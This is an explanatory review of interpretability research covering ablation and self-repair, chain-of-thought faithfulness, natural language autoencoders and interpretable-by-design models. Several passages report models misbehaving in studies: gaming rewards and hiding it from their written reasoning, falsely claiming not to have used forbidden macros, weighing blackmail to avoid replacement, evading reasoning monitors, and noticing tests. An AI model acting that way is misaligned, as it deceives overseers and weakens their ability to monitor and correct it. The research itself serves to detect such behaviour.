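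The low figure for neurons may partly reflect the size of the circuits. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, far more than the 100 or 200 that Arora and colleagues needed. Most of them may have scores too small to matter. Reuse was also low in the smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tried, but even those had more than 2,000 neurons. "Addition" may also be too broad a category. The same six neurons can handle "an" every time because the rule never changes, but different sums may need different neurons.

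For the same task, the two attribution methods found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that shared only 23 percent of their combined components. One of the methods found circuits for different tasks that shared 56 percent. A published circuit may therefore reflect the choice of method as much as the task.

Tracing can give an incomplete account of a computation even when researchers already know much of how it works. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year, and researchers had shown in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes tracing this prompt with a type of transcoder. The trace contained relevant features, including some for odd and even numbers. But the top feature for one of the likely answers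 promoted late years whatever the starting year, so it could promote 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Since the trace used only one prompt, it could also miss features that matter for other starting years.

### Backups and counterweights

Ablation is the main test of a circuit, but its results are easy to misread when components can replace each other. Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of the six neurons for "an" on 100 prompts. They switched off all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

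| Neurons still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered, because the others act as backups. Leave-one-out scores for the words of a prompt can fail in the same way. Not every community of neurons has backups, however. In one that copies names from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

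A related problem is self-repair, in which later components compensate for part of the loss caused by an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layer 18 of a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the repair.

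*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The other 0.3 is self-repair. On ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30 percent of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the model's internal list of numbers before it computes the scores. Removing a component usually makes these numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the correct token has a score of 10, enlarging the rest by 2 percent adds 0.2, even if no other component changes its output.

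Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the first one's signal by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the signal, so the second no longer subtracts 2 and the total falls to 0. The score drops by 3 instead of 5, which looks like self-repair, even though the way the second neuron responds to its input hasn't changed.

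To test this, the researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting them, the researchers varied their signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of later units:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral point, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Of the 81 later units, 68 responded in roughly a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how much self-repair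 in ordinary text works this way.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the size of an ablation's effect depends on how far the replacement value moves the signal, and researchers rarely control this. Setting a neuron to zero can move the signal much further than setting the neuron to its average. Shilov and colleagues used zeros and Arora and colleagues mainly used averages, so their results are not directly comparable.

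### Decisions spread over thousands of tokens

All these tests examine a single next-token prediction, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If each of 2,100 tokens needed a circuit as large as the 257 neurons for the Dallas question, the full explanation would have about 540,000 entries. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists sampling, multi-turn conversations, tool calls and self-repair among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach.

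A longer list of circuits would not show which tokens mattered to a model's decision. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues for studying reasoning sentence by sentence. It finds that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those where the model makes a plan or reconsiders an earlier step.

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning can be as misleading as removing a neuron, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it came back and counted the rounds until it stopped returning, using four models' reasoning in a test scenario that ends in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that set out a plan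 had more effect. A simpler test, which let the ideas return, had shown little difference between types of sentence.

Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning determines its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours answer B, and collected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A circuit for any one token in such reasoning would capture only a small part of the hint's influence.

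Controlled comparisons are even harder with agents, which act on their surroundings and then respond to the results. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model that had to choose its actions on live websites from a list. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page did not have. The best of many attempts to adjust particular attention heads and MLP layers fixed 8.9 percent of these errors and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid actions.

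The usual experiment for locating a cause compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action only 38 percent of the time. After one step, the two runs had diverged and were no longer comparable. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could recover the element's name from its action history when the researchers scrambled the list.

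A linear probe trained on the model's activations could predict fairly well, before the model wrote any tokens, whether it would invent an action. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of these errors but spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. Much of this benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and the probe did not explain why the agent invented actions.

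It is easier to trace where a claim in a long conversation came from. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to the message just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. The paper's method repeats attribution on each earlier message it finds until it reaches something the user wrote. Here it traces the promise to an earlier ruling that the customer was eligible, then to the customer's health reason and an insurance record the agent had looked up.

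On a benchmark with chains of up to 17 steps, tracing backwards this way raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 percent to 82–94 percent, depending on the model. Language models wrote most of the benchmark's correct answers, and people checked samples. The method needs only a transcript, and in many tests a small open model traced conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. It can therefore identify the eligibility ruling as the step to examine, but it cannot show how GPT-4.1 got from a health complaint and an insurance record to that ruling.

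## When a model explains itself in words

The airline could also ask its agent why it ruled the customer eligible for a refund. This is the easiest kind of explanation to get, because it takes only one more message and no access to the model's parameters. The reply is in ordinary sentences and addresses that specific decision.

But the model generates this reply by reading the conversation, including its own earlier ruling, and producing a likely continuation. Training shapes which continuations are likely, through explanations that people wrote and rewards for answers that people preferred. Neither checks an explanation against the computation behind the ruling, so a model can learn to give convincing reasons for a decision without learning to report how it reached that decision. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, although it had computed the sum differently.

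### Reasoning before the answer

Because a model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, called a chain of thought, can influence that answer, but an explanation it writes afterward cannot.

For some tasks, the chain of thought has to do part of the computation. Within the network, information only moves up through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token the model writes. If a task takes more dependent steps than the small Llama model's 32 layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Adding 36 and 59 takes a single pass through the layers, so any reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes before "95" may be unnecessary.

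Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026, seems to fit this account. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model's reasoning is readable by default. When a task gives it a motive to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, but it then does worse on hard tasks. We would expect this drop if hard tasks depend on the written steps.

Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain can leave out factors that influenced the answer. To calculate a drug dose, for example, a model may need to write down the patient's weight and several intermediate products. It can do so without mentioning that a remark in the prompt led it to use one formula rather than another.

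Researchers can change a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on that text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. Models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises. The model may never have relied on the text, or it may have relied on it but noticed and corrected the mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these tests, notes that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single score for a model means little.

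A model's written reasoning can also contradict its answer without any interference. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a mathematics problem on which Claude Opus 4.6's calculations consistently gave 24 but the model repeatedly answered 48, so someone reading only the calculations would have predicted the wrong output. The researchers had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers from its training data.

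### Hints that researchers plant

Researchers can be surer of what influenced an answer when they planted the influence themselves. In a typical test, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, as Macar and colleagues did, and check whether a model that switches to the hinted option mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could rationalise answers that came from superficial cues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic planted hints for newer reasoning models and found that they did not always mention the hints they used.

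Reasoning models describe what influenced their answers more often than their predecessors do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three of them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

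The difference affects how much a reader can learn by using the reasoning to check an answer. Suppose a cue decides 20 percent of a model's answers, and the model never mentions the cue when it had no effect. If the reasoning for an answer doesn't mention the cue, the chance that the cue decided that answer falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent for a model that reports 59 percent of influences, but only to about 19 percent for a model that reports 7 percent.

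An average rate can also hide large differences between types of hints. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, which gives the model something to discuss, while a helpful hint fits it. Some helpful hints may also have made no difference because the model would have solved the puzzle anyway, and leaving those out would not be unfaithful.

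All these tests use cues that people inserted, and such cues may be rare in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. If this happens systematically, something other than the arguments is producing the yes, and it appears in neither chain of thought. Models trained to reason were more faithful here too, but not entirely.

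A chain of thought can pass such tests and still be a poor basis for supervision. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model that appears faithful may omit key factors. It reports that monitorability varies sharply between model families. Users who see only the final answer have even less information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines open-weight models whose reasoning and final answers diverge.

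*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to this whole approach, which is that these tests compare a model's outputs with its other outputs. The tests can show that an explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour, but a consistent explanation may still misdescribe the computation.

### When training changes how the reasoning looks

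Chua and Evans also found evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. A reward model is a network that scores responses, usually by predicting which ones people would prefer. If it scores explanations by how good they sound, training can favour explanations that leave out an embarrassing influence on the answer.

Google found a clearer case when it analysed an existing training run to estimate how training affects a model's chain of thought. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run's penalty for reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, while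 signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the run began with 100 hacks and their number rose in line with those signs, to 126, the unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, although even openly discussed hacking had fallen by only about a tenth.

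In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though a single comparison between small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The mechanism is fairly general, because a penalty on an explanation rewards any change that makes the explanation look better, including leaving out what the developer most needed to read.

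Training pressure can make a model's written reasoning misleading even when it doesn't target talk about hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment in which open models were trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output probabilities. The models learned to hack, but their reasoning described actually solving the problem. The penalty may have favoured this kind of reasoning because the original model wrote about solving problems properly.

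Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' results as a training signal. thezvi thinks such practices have not seriously damaged monitoring so far, but suspects indirect pressure may be making it harder. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that please readers could also change its reasoning.

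Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a benchmark for this ability, and that the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. A high score makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of clean behaviour, though it does not mean that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

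### Planting a state instead of a hint

Putting a hint in the prompt tests whether a model reports something it has read. Researchers can test introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal state, by adding a steering vector for some concept to its activations and then asking what it notices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey showing that models can sometimes name the concept. Because the concept isn't in the prompt, a correct report has to depend on the activations.

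This is some evidence that self-reports can track internal states. But steering toward a concept usually makes the concept's name more likely in any reply, which weakens the evidence. A report that something is unusual would be more convincing if it came before the model had named the concept. A model that can sometimes detect a strong artificial signal may still be unable to describe the weaker, overlapping signals behind an ordinary answer.

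### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets a description in words without asking the model about itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built it from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h, inserted where a word would normally go in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

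L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely when it leads to a smaller error. The researchers measure success by explained variance, as in the SAE studies. A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

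Fresh copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each, then trained both networks on these descriptions. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors.

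The loss does not require the sentences to be true, or even readable, so the two networks could have developed a private code that hid information in the choice or order of words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing got worse during training.

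Editing the descriptions gives more direct evidence. Opus 4.6 can complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

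In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common. A random vector had a smaller effect. Because the edit did not insert the desired answer, it is better evidence than the mouse example that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

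### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

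The descriptions also pointed to things that the models did not write in their reasoning. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

Safety tests depend on models behaving as they would in real use, so it matters whether a model represents a situation as a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test in its reasoning, but one NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

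Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any of these tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses counted as test-aware. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

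With only 50 sessions, the true rate in real coding work could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 14 percent, so a score slightly above 5 percent means little. Three other comparisons make the result more credible. Descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluations than for real use. These mentions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model toward representations of being tested, and less frequent when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic made the mentions less frequent or had no effect.

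The measure can also miss a great deal. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly. If the relevant signal appears at only 10 tokens in a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 85 percent of the time. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not show how often a model represents itself as being tested.

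Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less work. But the model could then work out the answer from clues it had not put together earlier, and the result would depend on it answering honestly.

### Whether the sentences are invented

Some claims in an NLA's explanations are certainly false. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's explanation included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller model to check such claims against the original text. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular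 claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the passage. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer what a model in that situation would plausibly be thinking instead of reading it from the activation. Its first training examples were Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

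The same doubt applies to the NLA's most impressive test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit those biases. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could do so without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already held information from the documents. When it described chocolate as a known reward-model bias, that idea could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's parameters. Giving the verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku would help to distinguish these sources.

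Where a description comes from may not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead. Asking for an open description is also less likely to suggest an answer than asking a direct question. The researchers trained some verbalizers to answer questions about activations, and simple rewordings of the questions shifted their scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one verbalizer produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

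Other information may be impossible for the model to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. The number of tokens needed also limits the search. At about 500 tokens per description, covering every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical.

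The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they test in other ways. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate tracing of its features confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the tracing does not settle whether this interpretation is correct.

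## Whether better outputs must come at the cost of readability

The methods so far try to explain a model after training. Developers could instead train models that are easier to interpret, but these might write worse text or code. A recent proof seems to support this concern, and several teams have tested the concern by building such models.

### Why a complete explanation has to be long

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation. The proof needs a measurable version of each condition.

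| Condition | Measurable version |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | Even the shortest program that produces the right output from the input is long |
| Good performance | The model gives the right output a high probability |
| Completely faithful explanation | A fixed program can calculate the model's output probabilities from the explanation, to any precision |
| Interpretable explanation | The explanation is short |

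A short explanation may still be impossible to interpret, but nobody can take in one that is long enough. Suzuki and Wang therefore only have to show that the explanation cannot be short. With ℓ for its length in bits, the theorem is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct output y given the input x, so the first term is small when the model performs well. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c does not depend on the model.

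The inequality holds because an explanation of this kind also helps compress the right output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and give likelier outputs shorter codes, so that y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so this program must be at least as long as the shortest one that does. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

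Suppose a model has to output the birth dates of 100,000 people born in the same century, and the dates follow no pattern. Each date carries about 15 bits, so the full list carries about 1.5 million. If the model has stored none of the dates, an explanation of the model can be very short ("it guesses"), because the codes for the right answers contain all 1.5 million bits. If the model has stored every date, the codes take up almost no space, but the explanation has to contain the dates, which take about 217,000 characters at 7 bits per character.

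Randomness in the environment does not make a model's explanation longer. A record of 1,000 coin tosses has no short program that generates it, but a model that gives heads and tails equal chances is easy to explain completely. Only the part of the environment's complexity that the model has learned to predict makes the explanation longer.

### What the theorem leaves open

The birth-date example also shows how demanding complete faithfulness is. A person can understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers in it, but an explanation without the numbers would not meet this definition. Suzuki and Wang point out that a long, repetitive explanation always has a short equivalent. This does not shorten a list of birth dates, which is long and irregular even though its principle is simple.

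The theorem sets only a low minimum length for an explanation of a single answer. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, because the program can contain it. A 500-token essay carries at most about 8,300 bits, so the minimum for its explanation is at most about 1,200 characters, ignoring the constant. The minimum is much higher for an explanation of everything a model does. The constant depends on the program that interprets the explanation, so a reader who already knows the birth dates could manage with a much shorter text.

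Nobody can calculate the complexity of the environment a chatbot works in. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is high, and the long history of failed attempts to generate good text with smaller systems supports this.

The theorem does not limit partial explanations. An account of why a model refuses certain requests could be short and accurate, and so could an approximate account of everything it does. Suzuki and Wang leave it to future work to measure how faithful a short explanation can be. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will be incomplete.

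The theorem also does not show that a readable model must perform worse than an unreadable one. Two networks with the same output probabilities are subject to the same minimum length, even if one is far easier to trace. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can build the more readable network, and what they would have to give up to do so.

### Giving features their own neurons

An early attempt changed the function that neurons apply to their inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

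SoLU(x)_i = x_i × exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

The sum runs over the neurons in the layer, so strong activations suppress weak ones. If a feature activates one of four neurons at strength 4 and leaves the others at zero, that neuron outputs about 3.8. If a feature of the same overall size activates all four at strength 2, each outputs only 0.5. This favours features that have their own neuron.

SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. With an added LayerNorm step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. Training slowed by less than 1 percent.

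Evaluators looked at each neuron for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. The evaluators saw only 60 neurons from each model, so the five-neuron difference in the largest model could easily be due to chance.

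LayerNorm may have restored the performance by bringing back features spread over many neurons. SoLU shrinks these features, but LayerNorm can enlarge them again before the next layer uses them. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before, mainly among weak activations. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after.

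Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and think they understood the whole layer. They also later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. SoLU therefore made part of the network easier to read with almost no loss in performance, but it may have done so by making the rest harder to read.

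### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every connection has a nonzero weight. The researchers trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

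One study compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The program replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

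In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value selects the matching mark. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit.

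Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This strongly supports the explanation, because it predicted an error that nobody would expect from the model's usual behaviour.

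On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* looked for the meaning of single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had one in the sparse models, but not in dense models.

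Gao and colleagues found a conflict between quality and readability in models of a fixed size. Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. But when they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. A larger model has more possible connections to choose from, and each neuron uses fewer of them.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, whereas even the small Llama model has 8 billion parameters. They hoped later versions might reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but thought it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the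 size limit and the extra compute as problems.

### Letting only eight neurons fire

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) kept the connections and limited the activations. Its main model, trained on short children's stories, has five MLP layers with 8,192 neurons each, but only the eight most active neurons in each layer affect the output at each token.

GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons in the sparse model, then used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7 percent for a dense model with equally wide layers, so most of the improvement came from limiting the activations.

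Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 98 percent. With only 11 neurons active, it kept at least 95 percent of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "something", others respond to hunger or to a named character, and those in later layers make "eat" more likely. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "point" became more likely. But switching off all 11 neurons still left about a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons can partly replace them.

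The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95 percent of the probability, and the median was 12. These circuits are small, but the task was easy because the researchers chose prompts for which the model gave one word a probability of at least 80 percent. Also, no more than 40 neurons can be active at any token.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of the model to measure what the limit costs. The loss on new stories roughly followed the formula

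loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers, as a multiple of 256 neurons, and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent. Making the layers about 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

The difference in width is larger against a fully dense model, which matched the main model's loss with 1,024 neurons per layer instead of 8,192. The main model has to compute all 8,192 activations before it can pick the top eight, so its MLP layers need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's, even if the program then skips the inactive neurons. That is far less extra computation than removing weights requires, but modeling children's stories takes little knowledge of the world, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for large models.

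The researchers also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This supports the view that packing a computation into fewer neurons makes them harder to read. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which learn from text rather than by copying a much wider layer.

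A readable model can be useful even if it only writes children's stories, because researchers know which units it uses and can check their tools against them. When Korznikov and colleagues tried this, transcoders recovered the directions that the neurons add to the output better than SAEs did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47. The SAE did poorly even though each output of the layer was a sum of at most eight directions, the kind of sparse sum an SAE assumes.

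### Circuits that shrink without any pressure to do so

Ordinary training can also make a computation more compact. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They followed one 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model. All of them learned the rule within the first 2 percent of training.

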